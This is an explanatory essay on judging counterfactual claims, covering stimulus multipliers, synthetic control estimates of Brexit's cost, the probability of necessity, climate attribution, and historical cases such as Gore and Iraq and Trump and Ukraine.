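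Most of the dissent is about the size of the effect. A multiplier of 0.5 means that the law displaced a lot of private activity but still raised output and employment in 2010. To argue that the law raised unemployment, someone would have to find a negative multiplier, and few studies do. A language model can therefore be fairly confident that unemployment would have been higher in 2010 without the law, and much less confident that it would have been a full point higher. The answer can differ for later years, because CBO expects the extra debt to leave GDP up to 0.2% lower after 2016.

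### Synthetic control and Brexit

Synthetic control is a way to study a policy that affected one country or state. Researchers build a stand-in for that place from a weighted average of others:

Y(0) for the UK = w₁ × (country 1) + w₂ × (country 2) + …

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A computer picks the weights that make the average follow the real country as closely as possible before the policy, then keeps them fixed. Suppose an average with a weight of 60% on the United States and 40% on Italy matched the UK well until 2016. If American output then grew by 20% and Italian output by 5%, the average grew by 14%. If the UK grew by 8%, the estimated loss is 6 percentage points.

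The method assumes that the stand-in would have kept matching the real country without the policy. This assumption can fail if another shock affects the countries differently, or if the policy also hurts the comparison countries. A reader should check how close the match was before the policy, which countries got the weight, and whether the result holds when researchers drop one of them. Researchers can also run the same procedure on countries that did not adopt the policy. If many of those show equally large "effects", the estimate is weak evidence that the policy made a difference.

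The first Brexit estimates of this kind came soon after the 2016 referendum, and journalists called the stand-in a doppelgänger. Born, Müller and colleagues found in *The Economic Consequences of the Brexit Vote* (2017) that the vote had already cost the UK 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2017, before it left the EU. Their later version, *The Costs of Economic Nationalism* (2019), put the loss at 1.7% to 2.5% by the end of 2018. John Springford of the Centre for European Reform (CER), a pro-EU think tank, put it at 5.5% by mid-2022.

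*The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GDP was 6% to 8% lower by 2025 than it would have been without the vote. The 8% comes from comparing the UK with 33 other countries. The synthetic control gave 61.4% of the weight to the United States, 10.9% to Estonia, 9.5% to Greece and the rest to five more countries. To avoid depending on those weights, Bloom and colleagues averaged the resulting estimate with four others that used simpler weights, such as equal weights or weights based on trade with the UK. The five estimates ranged from 6% to 10%. When they ran the synthetic control on every other country in turn, the UK ranked lowest for GDP and investment, though less clearly for employment and productivity.

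The 6% comes from a difference-in-differences comparison of about 7,000 British firms. Bloom and colleagues scored each firm from 0 to 1 on its ties to the EU before the vote, averaging six measures such as exports, imports and EU staff. They then estimated:

Yᵢₜ = β × Eᵢ × Postₜ + fᵢ + mₜ + eᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is an outcome for firm i in year t, such as its employment growth. Eᵢ is the firm's EU score, and Postₜ is 0 before the referendum and 1 after it. The term fᵢ accounts for lasting differences between firms, mₜ accounts for anything that affected all firms in the same year, and eᵢₜ is whatever remains. β is the effect of interest. A firm with an average score of 0.1 had employment growth about half a percentage point a year lower after the vote than it would have had with a score of zero.

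This comparison does not rely on other countries, and it controls for how hard covid-19 hit each firm. But firms with strong EU ties were already growing faster before 2016, so Bloom and colleagues compared growth rates and had to assume that these firms would otherwise have kept growing faster. They also treat firms without EU ties as unaffected, which probably makes the estimate too small, since those firms' customers may have had less to spend. They found no significant effect on exposed firms' sales growth or output per worker. The productivity loss appears only in a broader measure that also accounts for capital.

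The economist Julian Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, thinks the 8% estimate is almost entirely wrong. Jessop calls the comparison group a strange mix and asks why it leaves out Germany and France. Since 2016, the UK economy has grown slightly less per person than France's and slightly more than Germany's. Adding 8% to the UK's growth would have put it far ahead of both, which Jessop finds hard to believe. Jessop considers America the real outlier because of its cheap energy, government spending and AI boom.

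The point about America is strong, because a single country supplies most of the stand-in. But Bloom and colleagues still found a 6% loss when they used the weighting that favours large, nearby European economies. Germany and France are imperfect comparisons too, because Brexit made it harder for them to trade with the UK, and Germany had its own energy crisis. Jessop's argument about employment is stronger. Bloom and colleagues put the employment loss at 3% to 4%, and Jessop questions where so many extra workers would have come from when unemployment was already about 4%. *The costs of separation* (Springford and Spisak, 2026) also cites estimates that migration rules after Brexit added about 207,000 foreign-born workers overall.

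The comparison gets weaker over time. According to CER's *Welcome to Doppelgänger Britain*, Springford stopped running the CER model because too many later shocks had hit countries differently. Springford said the rise in energy prices "killed the model". The same article reports that the economist Jonathan Portes puts the loss at 2% to 3% and points out that the doppelgänger can show slower growth but not the reason for it. Researchers also have to decide when Brexit began. *Measuring the Regional Economic Cost of Brexit* (Alabrese, Edenhofer and colleagues, 2026) gives regional estimates using both 2016 and 2020 as starting dates.

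Axios' *The cost of Brexit, 10 years later* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the 6% to 8% range had not changed after an update with data to the end of 2025. Bloom and colleagues now put the loss of investment at 12% to 13%, compared with 12% to 18% before. Economists disagree far less about the direction of the effect than about its size. The Clark Center's *Brexit* reports that the vast majority of economists on its American and European panels expect new trade barriers to reduce trade and eventually productivity. A language model can therefore agree with some confidence when a user says Brexit made Britain poorer than it would have been. If the user says it cost 8% of GDP, the model should add that credible estimates go as low as about 2%.

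### When the imagined case is far from the data

The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng showed in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006) why some questions get a different answer from every analyst. Suppose past stimulus packages ranged from 1% to 3% of GDP, and two formulas fit their results about equally well. In one, the boost equals the size of the package, s, while the other has diminishing returns, with a boost of 1.2s − 0.1s².

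| Size of package (% of GDP) | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

The choice of formula hardly matters within the range of the data. But for a package of 10% of GDP, which is outside that range, one formula's estimate is five times the other's, and the analyst cannot tell from past packages which is right. King and Zeng call this model dependence, meaning that the conclusion comes from the analyst's choice of formula and not from the data.

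King and Zeng test whether the imagined case lies inside the convex hull of the data. With one variable, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest. With two, it is the shape a rubber band would make around all the points on a graph. A case can fall outside the hull even when each of its values is ordinary. For example, a data set may contain rich countries and dictatorships but no rich dictatorships, so a question about a rich country becoming a dictatorship would fall outside the hull. Analysts can run the test before choosing any formula. King and Zeng applied it to a study of UN peacekeeping after civil wars and found that two formulas that fit the data almost equally well gave very different estimates of what the peacekeepers had achieved.

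An answer that passes the test can still be wrong, because the comparison may be unfair in other ways. But the test helps explain why some counterfactuals about an event are harder to estimate than others. A forecaster in 2016 had to imagine an advanced economy leaving the EU, which none had ever done. A researcher looking back has to imagine the UK staying in, and can use the many rich trading countries that went through no similar exit as comparisons. The effect of the 2009 stimulus is hard to estimate both in advance and in hindsight, because so few earlier packages came during a deep recession with interest rates near zero.

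### One hypothesis, 73 teams

Analysts can also disagree when they use the same data. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same international survey data. Each team tested whether more immigration reduces public support for government social policies.

Breznau and the other organisers report effects ranging from large and negative to large and positive. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, about a sixth were significantly positive, and the rest were not distinguishable from zero. The organisers recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, such as which countries and control variables it used, but these decisions left more than 95% of the variation in the results unexplained. *The replication crisis* (2022), a summary from the University of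 Luxembourg, adds that the researchers' expertise and prior expectations did not explain it either.

Maya Mathur, Christian Covington and Tyler VanderWeele argued in 2023 that the teams disagreed less than it appears. They said nearly all the estimated effects were small by ordinary standards, and the teams differed mainly over whether those effects were positive or negative. On that reading, the teams collectively found that immigration makes little difference to support for social policies. The question was also unusually loose, with no particular law or date to study, so estimates of a specific policy may well vary less.

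The experiment is still a good reason not to rest an answer on one study. Each of the 73 teams could have published a respectable paper, and readers would not have seen the other 72 teams' results. A user who cites one paper showing that immigration erodes the welfare state may be quoting it accurately, but a language model should check what other researchers found before agreeing.

### Ranking the evidence

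A language model that has found several estimates needs some idea of which to trust most. For the effect of a particular policy, a reasonable starting order is:

1. Randomised trials of the same policy on similar people.
2. Several studies with different comparison groups or methods that point the same way.
3. One difference-in-differences or synthetic control study that passes the checks described above.
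4. Simulations, especially when economists with rival models agree.
5. Simple before-and-after comparisons, comparisons with one hand-picked country, and missed forecasts.

Quality within each level matters a good deal, so a synthetic control with a poor match before the policy deserves less weight than a careful simulation. The order also helps the model stay even-handed, because the model can apply it to a study before considering which side the result favours.

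Critics of such rankings argue that they undervalue theory and knowledge of the case. Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright made this argument about randomised trials in 2018, saying that a trial shows what happened to the people in it, but that we have to understand why it happened to know whether it will happen elsewhere. For the 2009 stimulus, the list ranks studies of past spending above simulations, and several of those studies point to multipliers below one. A language model that followed the list mechanically would miss the theoretical reason to expect a larger multiplier in 2009, which is that spending does more when the central bank will not raise interest rates in response.

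Knowing the details of a case can also show that an explanation is wrong. Bloom and colleagues cite research showing that UK goods trade with the EU fell only once the new trading rules began in 2021. Any economic loss before then must have come mostly from something else, such as firms putting off investment. A synthetic control alone could not show that.

But theory and case knowledge are also the easiest kinds of evidence to distort. Nearly anyone can think of a reason why an unwelcome study does not apply to their country. Before letting such a reason override the ranking, a language model should check that the reason has independent support and would count just as much if the study had favoured the other side. The argument about interest rates passes this test because it would apply equally to a Republican tax cut enacted in the same conditions. The specific complaint about America's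 weight in the comparison also passes, but Jessop's feeling that 8% is too large is not enough by itself.

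## From an average effect to a single case

Even a perfect estimate of a policy's average effect does not show that the policy caused a particular outcome. Imagine that the United Nations drew lots to decide which of 200 similar wars would get a mediator. Of the 100 wars with a mediator, 60 reached a ceasefire within a year, compared with 40 of the 100 without one. If we ignore sampling error, mediation raised the chance of a ceasefire from 40% to 60%. Suppose a user then asks a language model to agree that the mediator caused a particular one of the 60 ceasefires. Some of those 60 wars might have reached a ceasefire anyway, and we can't tell from the lottery which ones.

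### Effects of causes and causes of effects

The question of what mediation does to wars is about the effects of a cause, while the question of why this war stopped is about the causes of an effect. Holland's distinction between the two goes back to John Stuart Mill, who remarked in 1843 that the effects of causes are much easier to study. Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg argue in *Fitting Science Into Legal Contexts* (2014) that questions about the causes of effects need their own framing and possibly different data.

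*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) illustrates the difference with a woman called Ann, who has a headache. In a large trial, 30% of headaches went away within half an hour with aspirin and 12% without it. If Ann is like the people in the trial, those two numbers are all she needs to decide whether to take aspirin. But suppose she has taken it and her headache has gone. To know whether the aspirin cured her, she would have to know whether the headache would have gone anyway, and she can no longer find that out.

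### The probability of necessity

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a quantity for questions like Ann's. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an outcome which did occur would not have occurred without the cause. For the imaginary wars:

PN = P(no ceasefire without mediation | mediation took place and a ceasefire followed)

No study can measure this directly, because each war shows only one of its two potential outcomes. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how low and how high PN can be when the data come from a randomised trial. Write x for mediation and x′ for no mediation, y for a ceasefire and y′ for no ceasefire. Then:

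- PN is at least the larger of 0 and [P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x).
- PN is at most the smaller of 1 and P(y′ | x′) / P(y | x).

For the wars, the lower limit is (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.6, or one third, and the upper limit is 0.6 / 0.6, or 1. The chance that a given ceasefire was due to mediation could therefore be anywhere from one third to 1.

The range is wide because very different mixtures of wars would produce the same results. The table sorts 100 wars by how each would turn out with and without a mediator.

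| How the war would go | If mediation never prevents a ceasefire | If it sometimes does | If it often does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire either way | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Ceasefire only with a mediator | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Ceasefire only without a mediator | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| No ceasefire either way | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| **Total ceasefires with mediation** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Total ceasefires without mediation** | 40 | 40 | 40 |
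| **PN** | 20/60 = 1/3 | 30/60 = 1/2 | 60/60 = 1 |

Even a lottery covering a million wars would not narrow the range, because the data would look the same under all three columns. In a real study, sampling error would also make the two limits uncertain.

Other numbers give narrower ranges. For Ann's aspirin, the lower limit is (0.30 − 0.12) / 0.30, so there is at least a 60% chance that it cured her. The upper limit can fall below 100% if the outcome was likely without the treatment. If mediation had raised the chance of a ceasefire from 70% to 80%, PN would be between 12.5% and 37.5%. A language model could then say that this ceasefire would probably have happened anyway, even though mediation helps on average.

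### Does mediation ever prevent a ceasefire?

If mediation never prevents a ceasefire, only the first column of the table is possible, and PN is exactly one third. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It turns the lower limit into an exact value:

PN = [P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x) = 1 − 1/RR

RR is the risk ratio, P(y | x) / P(y | x′), which is 1.5 for the wars.

Monotonicity is much stronger than the claim that mediation helps on average, because it fails if mediation makes the outcome worse in even one war. In politics it is often doubtful. One side might fight on in the hope that the mediator will bring a better offer, or a faction might reject a deal because foreigners arranged it. A law that lets more people carry guns could prevent one killing and cause another. A stimulus can create one person's job and displace another's. The assumption is easier to accept for a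 cash grant that helps families pay their rent, since extra money rarely causes anyone to miss a payment. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) develops ways to estimate the probability of necessity (PN) under monotonicity or an alternative assumption, and warns that both may fail in practice.

Researchers can sometimes show that monotonicity, here the assumption that mediation never prevents a ceasefire, is false. If it were true, mediating in every war would produce at least as many ceasefires as the real mix of mediated and unmediated wars, and mediating in none would produce at most as many. A trial that contradicts either prediction rules the assumption out, but matching both does not prove it.

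When monotonicity fails, PN goes up, because each ceasefire that mediation prevented must be offset by an extra one that it produced to keep the average gain at 20 points. So a critic who shows that some talks backfired, without changing the estimated average, strengthens the case that the successful talks made a difference.

### Whether the average fits the case

These limits apply only if the war in question is like the wars in the lottery. Dawid and colleagues point out that Ann might take aspirin only when she feels really ill. In that case, taking it is a sign that she was less likely to recover, and the trial's 12% is too high for her. Mediators choose their wars too. Some go where both sides are ready to talk, and others go where the fighting is worst, so a war that attracted a mediator may have had a much better or worse chance than 40% of stopping without one.

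Tian and Pearl show how much this can matter with an invented lawsuit over a Mr A, who chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which puts the lower limit for PN at only 12.5%. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken it. Since 28 non-users did die, none of the users would have died without the drug, so it must have killed Mr A. They contrived the numbers to make the point, and real data would rarely give such a clean answer.

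Details of the case can also narrow the range. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) shows how to narrow it when other variables in the case are observable, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does so using partial knowledge of how the causes are connected. For a ceasefire, it would help to know whether the two sides had agreed on terms before the mediator arrived. Historical case studies collect this sort of evidence.

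### The same problem in climate science

Scientists face this gap when they study whether climate change was behind a heatwave or flood. They often use climate models to estimate the chance of such an event with human-caused warming, p₁, and without it, p₀. The National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change* (2016), a review by the bodies that advise the US government on science, gives the usual formula:

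fraction of attributable risk = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

This is the lower limit for PN under another name. In *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015) explain that it equals PN only if the comparison is unconfounded and monotonicity holds. They consider both assumptions reasonable for many weather events. Researchers set the greenhouse gas levels in the simulations, which avoids confounding, and it is hard to see how extra warming would prevent a heatwave. Monotonicity is less plausible for most policies, which may cause an outcome in some cases and prevent it in others.

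Hannart and colleagues apply the formula to the European heatwave of 2003. From a wide range of estimates, they pick illustrative values of one such summer in 1,250 years without human emissions and one in 125 years with them, which gives a PN of 0.9. They also calculate the probability of sufficiency, the chance that emissions would have produced the heatwave in a world that had neither, and get 0.007. So it can be true both that the heatwave would probably not have happened without emissions and that emissions alone were very unlikely to produce one that year. Likewise, "the generals were exhausted" does not rebut "the mediator made the difference", because the ceasefire may have needed both.

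The answer also depends on how the event is defined. If the question is why Europe had at least one such heatwave in 200 years, both probabilities are about 0.8, on the unrealistic assumption that the climate stayed constant within each scenario. A language model should likewise check whether a user means a ceasefire in that week or at any time that year. For weather, though, *Uncertain Numbers, Clear Causes* (Otto, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports that differences between datasets often explain more of the variation in results than the precise definition does.

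Climate scientists are fairly open about these limits. In their 2016 review, the National Academies acknowledged that most studies consider a class of similar events instead of the one that happened. The review committee also wrote, in a passage reproduced in *Attribution of extreme weather events?* (2016), that usually nobody can say definitively whether climate change "caused" an event, because natural variability almost always plays a part. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) rates confidence by type of weather, highest for extreme heat and cold and lowest for events such as thunderstorms and tornadoes.

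Writers sometimes drop the caveats. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) describes the attributable fraction as simply the probability that human influence was necessary for the event. Domingo, Parnell and Stephenson note in *Climate change attribution* that news stories often leave out the uncertainty ranges, and that an event can become twice as likely and still be extremely rare.

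### Two claims, two levels of confidence

"This policy raises the chance of Y" and "Y happened because of this policy" need separate levels of confidence. A language model could be 95% sure that mediation makes ceasefires more likely and still know only that the chance it produced a particular ceasefire is at least a third. The model could reply, "Mediation does seem to help end wars. It may well have made the difference here, but evidence from similar wars can't show that it probably did."

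Even when an action's average effect is small, its effect in a single case can be clear. Hannart and colleagues imagine somebody firing a gun in a public place that looks deserted and hitting a person a kilometre away. Such a shot would almost never hit anyone, but without it the victim would certainly have been unhurt. They also think scientists are sometimes too cautious when they say that emissions did not cause a heatwave and only made heatwaves like it more likely. If the PN is 0.9, that statement is probably wrong. A language model can make the same mistake if it talks only about averages whenever someone asks about a particular event.

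The opposite mistake is to let a general pattern override the facts of the case. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues asked language models to rewrite 2,377 short scenarios as if some detail had been different. In one, a professor has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he plays classical music on the drive to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. Asked what would have happened if he had played music, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that the sky would have been clear, although music doesn't affect the weather. The leading models tested scored about 54% on average, though newer models may do better. A model would make the same kind of mistake if it argued that a particular ceasefire was due to mediation because ceasefires usually follow mediation.

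The same caution applies to claims from the left and the right. Evidence about average effects rarely proves that a rifle ban would have saved the victims of a particular shooting, or that handing someone to immigration officers would have prevented a murder they later committed.

### When courts and voters need a verdict

One objection is that people have to reach verdicts on single cases anyway. *Causality and Association* (2007) notes that a court must decide even when scientific knowledge is incomplete, and Scheines makes the same point in *Causation Truth Law*. Voters likewise have to keep a government or remove it. A range from one third to 1 may look like a way of avoiding the question.

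Courts can reach a verdict despite uncertainty because the law sets a standard of proof. In a civil case, the person suing usually has to show that the defendant's action more likely than not caused the harm. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required a risk ratio above 2, which guarantees a PN above one half if there is no confounding. But Dawid and colleagues stress that a ratio below 2 does not show that PN is below one half. The mediator's ratio is 1.5, so a court using this rule would give the mediator no credit for the ceasefire, even though PN could be as high as 1. The ruling would settle the legal dispute, but it would not establish whether the ceasefire would have happened without the mediator.

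Legal verdicts can also depend on a comparison that judges choose for policy reasons. When governments sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, the companies could argue that smokers die earlier and so cost health services less. Dawid and colleagues explain that courts have usually rejected this argument. The courts instead compare the real world with one in which people smoke less and are healthier as a result, but live no longer. That may be a fair way to assign liability, but it is not an estimate of what would have happened if people had smoked less.

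Institutions can sometimes act without deciding what caused a particular case. The United States compensates Vietnam veterans for diseases linked to Agent Orange, a herbicide its forces sprayed during the war, based on evidence that exposure raises the risk. Similarly, voters choosing a policy for the next war need to know its average effect, and those judging a leader's past decision can ask whether it made a good outcome more likely, given what the leader knew.

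Some voters will still want to know whether the government deserves credit for this ceasefire, and a language model should answer as far as the evidence allows. It can say "probably yes" if the lower limit is above one half, and "probably not" if the upper limit is below one half. For the imaginary war, it should say that the chance that mediation made the difference is at least one in three, but that the data cannot show whether it is above one half.

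## Judging claims about leaders, wars and turning points

A language model could count cases among the 200 imaginary wars, but it can't do the same when a user says that the United States would not have invaded Iraq under Al Gore, because there was only one 2000 election and one decision to invade. Scholars often argue about such claims, and some have set out criteria for telling a careful answer from a careless one.

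Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that anyone who explains a single event relies on a counterfactual. When experiments are impossible, a researcher who thinks that C caused E can either compare real cases that are otherwise alike, some with C and some without, to see whether E goes along with C, or imagine the same case without C and argue about whether E would still have happened. The second approach has to rest on general principles, such as how leaders usually respond to threats, and on facts about the case.

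Fearon's main example is the First World War. Stephen Van Evera blamed it partly on a "cult of the offensive", the belief among Europe's leaders that whoever attacked first would have a huge advantage. Without that belief, Van Evera argued, countries would have mobilised more slowly and the crisis of 1914 would probably have stayed local. Scott Sagan replied that countries with purely defensive armies could not have protected their allies, which might have made war more likely. Since nobody could rerun 1914, they had to argue about how much the belief mattered by comparing the plausibility of imagined alternatives.

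Ranking causes requires imagining more than one alternative history. Someone who says that George W. Bush mattered more to the Iraq War than the attacks of 11 September 2001 has to imagine both Gore as president after the attacks and Bush as president without them. Stieb (2023) reports in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* that few analysts dispute that, without the attacks, an invasion under Bush would have been almost inconceivable. They disagree a good deal about whether Gore would have invaded after the attacks.

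Fearon also warns against calling everything that made a difference a cause. Pascal suggested that history would have changed if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, but her nose is a poor explanation of the First World War. Similarly, if Gore would have stayed out of Iraq, a confusing ballot paper in Florida may have been necessary for the war, but it would still be odd to say that ballot design causes wars.

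### Criteria for a good counterfactual

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin published the first systematic list of criteria in 1996. Levy revised and extended the list in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015). Most of the examples in the table are Levy's.

| Criterion | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | What exactly changes, what follows, and how? | "No war in 1914" could mean no world war, or no war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia either. |
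| Minimal rewrite | Could the change easily have happened? | The plot to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand could easily have failed. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would have needed a different history. |
| Cotenability | Can all the assumptions be true together? | An America with cars but without the technology for railways is hard to imagine. |
| Established theory | Do well-supported generalisations link the change to the result? | An explanation invented for one war, with no support from anywhere else, fails. |
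| Historical accuracy | Does the story fit what people believed and wanted at the time? | A claim about a president has to fit that president's record. |
| Short time horizon | Is the result close enough to predict? | Europe in 1915 is easier to predict than Europe in 2015. |
| Redirecting events | Could something have pushed history back onto its old course? | If one crisis had passed, another might have started the same war. |
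| Rival counterfactuals | Is the story more plausible than the best opposing one? | Peace under Gore has to beat war under Gore. |

Cotenability, the requirement that the assumptions can hold together, is the easiest criterion to break by accident. The economic historian Robert Fogel tried to measure how much railways had contributed to American growth by imagining the country without them. He supposed that other technologies, including the car, would have developed instead. Jon Elster objected that the technology needed for cars would also have made railways possible. Fearon points out that the relevant question is whether removing railways would also have changed other things that affected growth, not whether railways were bound to be invented.

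Events that return history to its original course often come from people who can see what is coming. Richard Ned Lebow argued that if the archduke had survived, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to adopt a defensive strategy by 1917, making war much less likely. Levy replies that German leaders could foresee this too, and would have had a strong reason to attack first. McGeorge Bundy, a White House adviser during the Vietnam War, made a similar point about the attack on an American base at Pleiku that preceded US escalation in 1965. He compared such attacks to streetcars, because another would soon come along.

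Historians do not all accept this list. In Elman, Ferguson and Mueller's *H-Diplo/ISSF Forum on “Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis”* (2017), Niall Ferguson would drop the criterion about theory because he knows of no well-established generalisations in history. Levy admits that international relations has very few, and accepts narrower ones that hold under particular conditions. Ferguson would also allow only alternatives that people at the time considered and left some record of. Levy finds this too strict, since records get lost and leaders sometimes overlook options they could have taken. When a language model cites a written record, the user can at least check it.

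### Would Gore have invaded Iraq?

Bush won the presidency by beating Gore in Florida by 537 votes. Many people blame the Iraq War on Bush and his neoconservative advisers, who wanted to use American power to remove hostile governments and spread democracy. On that view, Gore would have kept the country out of Iraq. The political scientist Frank Harvey argued in *Explaining the Iraq War* that Gore would have gone to war too.

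Harvey thinks Gore would probably have followed much the same path to war. UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, when Gore was vice-president, and the Clinton administration bombed the country that year. As a candidate in 2000, Gore said it was US policy to see Saddam Hussein gone. In Harvey's account, any president would have wanted the inspectors back after 9/11, and Gore would have faced fierce criticism over their absence. The only way to get them back was to threaten force through Congress and the UN, as Bush did in late 2002. Many of Bush's hard-line advisers opposed that approach, while Gore and most Democrats supported it.

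The claim that Gore would have stayed out of Iraq does well on several criteria. It is clear once it includes a date and distinguishes an invasion from air strikes: "If Gore had won in 2000 and 9/11 had still happened, US ground forces would not have invaded Iraq by the end of 2003." Changing a few hundred votes is a very small rewrite of history, and three years is a fairly short period to project over. But Levy, who uses this case as an example of a good minimal rewrite, stresses that we can't infer what Gore would have done in office from how easy it is to imagine him winning.

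Cotenability is harder to establish, because replacing the president would change much else. Lebow, reviewing Harvey's book, objected that the public worried about Iraq largely because the Bush administration kept telling it to. If so, nobody can assume that Gore would have faced the same public pressure. Harvey (2012), in *Author’s Response to H-Diplo*, answered that Democrats and officials from three administrations had helped to create the fear of Iraqi weapons. He added that public support for Bush rose when Bush turned to the UN, the approach Gore favoured.

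The historical evidence on whether Gore would have avoided war with Iraq is mixed. Lebow warned against taking politicians' statements at face value. Harvey agreed that such statements prove little alone, but said that hardly any could support the view that Gore would have avoided war. Harvey overstated this, because Gore warned in a San Francisco speech in September 2002 that attacking Iraq could seriously damage the fight against terrorism, though he also called for an international coalition to deal with Iraq's weapons. A politician out of office risks little by opposing a war, so the speech is useful evidence but not decisive.

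Saunders (2013) argues that presidents' beliefs about threats affect how they want to fight, and therefore whether they fight at all. Bush disliked nation-building and expected a limited operation. Gore thought a war would require rebuilding Iraq afterwards, which would have made invading look much more burdensome. In a follow-up post on the blog Duck of Minerva (2013), Saunders adds that Democrats who went along with the war once Bush had put Iraq on the agenda might never have put it there themselves.

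Saddam Hussein could have pushed events towards war. He wanted Iran and Israel to think that he might still have powerful weapons, so he would have had a reason to obstruct inspectors whoever was president. A crisis over inspections was therefore quite likely under Gore too, but it might not have ended in an invasion.

Harvey's best methodological point is that researchers usually compare the real war under Bush with an imagined peace under Gore, and forget to consider an imagined war under Gore. Which imagined outcome is more plausible depends heavily on what Bush was doing at the UN, and Stieb describes a dispute over this. Melvyn Leffler thinks that Bush remained undecided until early 2003 and gave inspections a real chance. Stieb and Michael Mazarr think that the administration had committed itself much earlier to removing Saddam, and Stieb adds that it set a standard the inspections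 could hardly meet. If Leffler is right, sincere diplomacy still led to war, and it could have done so under Gore. If Bush had already made up his mind, the same diplomacy under a less committed president might have ended with inspectors staying in Iraq.

### How detail lowers probability

Harvey's path to war is a chain of events, like the earlier five-step example in which each step has an 80% chance given the steps before it. Those figures are only illustrative.

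| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gore makes Iraq a priority after 9/11 | 80% | 80% |
| He threatens force to get inspectors back in | 80% | 64% |
| Iraq fails to cooperate fully | 80% | 51% |
| Gore decides that inspections have failed | 80% | 41% |
| He invades instead of bombing or waiting | 80% | 33% |

Even when no single step in an account of what "would have happened" looks doubtful, extra detail makes the account less probable as well as more vivid, so a persuasive one deserves some suspicion. Levy recommends a moderate amount of detail, because an account with too little is impossible to test.

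The 33% is the chance of this one route to war, and there may be others. If Gore had a further 10% chance of going to war some other way, such as after a new terrorist attack, the total would be 43%. A detailed story of peace under Gore, in which he catches Osama bin Laden, then negotiates a new inspection deal, then keeps Congress on his side, is also improbable, but he could have avoided an invasion in many other ways.

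The table also shows which step to argue about. If the first four steps stay at 80% but the last drops to 50%, the chance of the whole story falls to about 20%. Harvey's evidence is weakest for the last step, because supporting inspections and threats is not the same as ordering an invasion while inspectors are still at work. A language model could reasonably say that Gore probably would not have invaded, with a probability of about 70%.

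### Would Russia have invaded Ukraine under Trump?

Shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Donald Trump told a conservative conference that this "horrific disaster would never have happened" if he had been president. The Week's *Would Putin have invaded Ukraine with Trump in the White House?* quotes the speech, in which Trump said that Russia had respected America under his administration and that Joe Biden looked weak. The Hill's *No, Trump would not have stopped Russia's invasion of Ukraine* cites a poll in which most American voters agreed that Vladimir Putin would not have invaded under Trump, with Republicans more convinced than Democrats.

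The best argument for the claim is about deterrence. The Washington Examiner's *Peace in Ukraine requires strength in America* points to the chaotic withdrawal from Afghanistan, the end of US opposition to the Nord Stream II gas pipeline between Russia and Germany, and Biden's suggestion that a "minor incursion" might bring a weaker response. The Washington Examiner's *Trump is right, the Ukraine war should never have happened* adds that American warships had left the Black Sea before the invasion, and that large weapons deliveries began only a month after it. Putin may have concluded that an invasion would have few consequences for him. Trump's unpredictability could have made those consequences harder to estimate. Trump's supporters also note that Russia attacked Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, under Democratic presidents, and launched no new invasion in Trump's first term. That is a very small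 sample, and Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 under Bush.

The best case against it is that Putin had long wanted control of Ukraine, whoever was in the White House. Goldgeier and Taylor (2025), in *NATO Did Not Cause Putin’s Imperial War*, argue that his imperial beliefs explain this aim far better than anything NATO did. *Plan Z* compares explanations based on Russia's security with others on four questions about the war, and finds that the evidence on all four is hard to reconcile with security as the main motive. If Putin valued Ukraine that highly and expected a quick victory, only a very large threat could have stopped him. Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, calls the invasion a failure of deterrence, but perhaps an unavoidable one.

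The claim that Putin "would not have invaded" under Trump could also be true for two very different reasons. Trump could have frightened Putin into holding back, or he could have given Putin enough that no invasion was necessary. In a History News Network article, the political scientist Nicholas Creel says an invasion would probably have been unnecessary because Trump was so set on undermining NATO. Creel means this as an attack on Trump, but it would make Trump's claim literally true. A model should find out whether the user is talking about the invasion itself or about Trump's strength as a leader.

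A different president in 2022 requires a fairly small change to history. Trump fell short of an Electoral College tie in 2020 by fewer than 43,000 votes across three states, though that is a good deal more than the 537 Gore needed in 2000. If the claim covers only 2022, the period it has to predict is also short. The claim that Putin would never have invaded is much harder to defend, because he could have waited. If his aims were as deep-rooted as Goldgeier and Taylor think, a postponed invasion is a serious possibility, and it would be the kind of redirecting event Levy describes.

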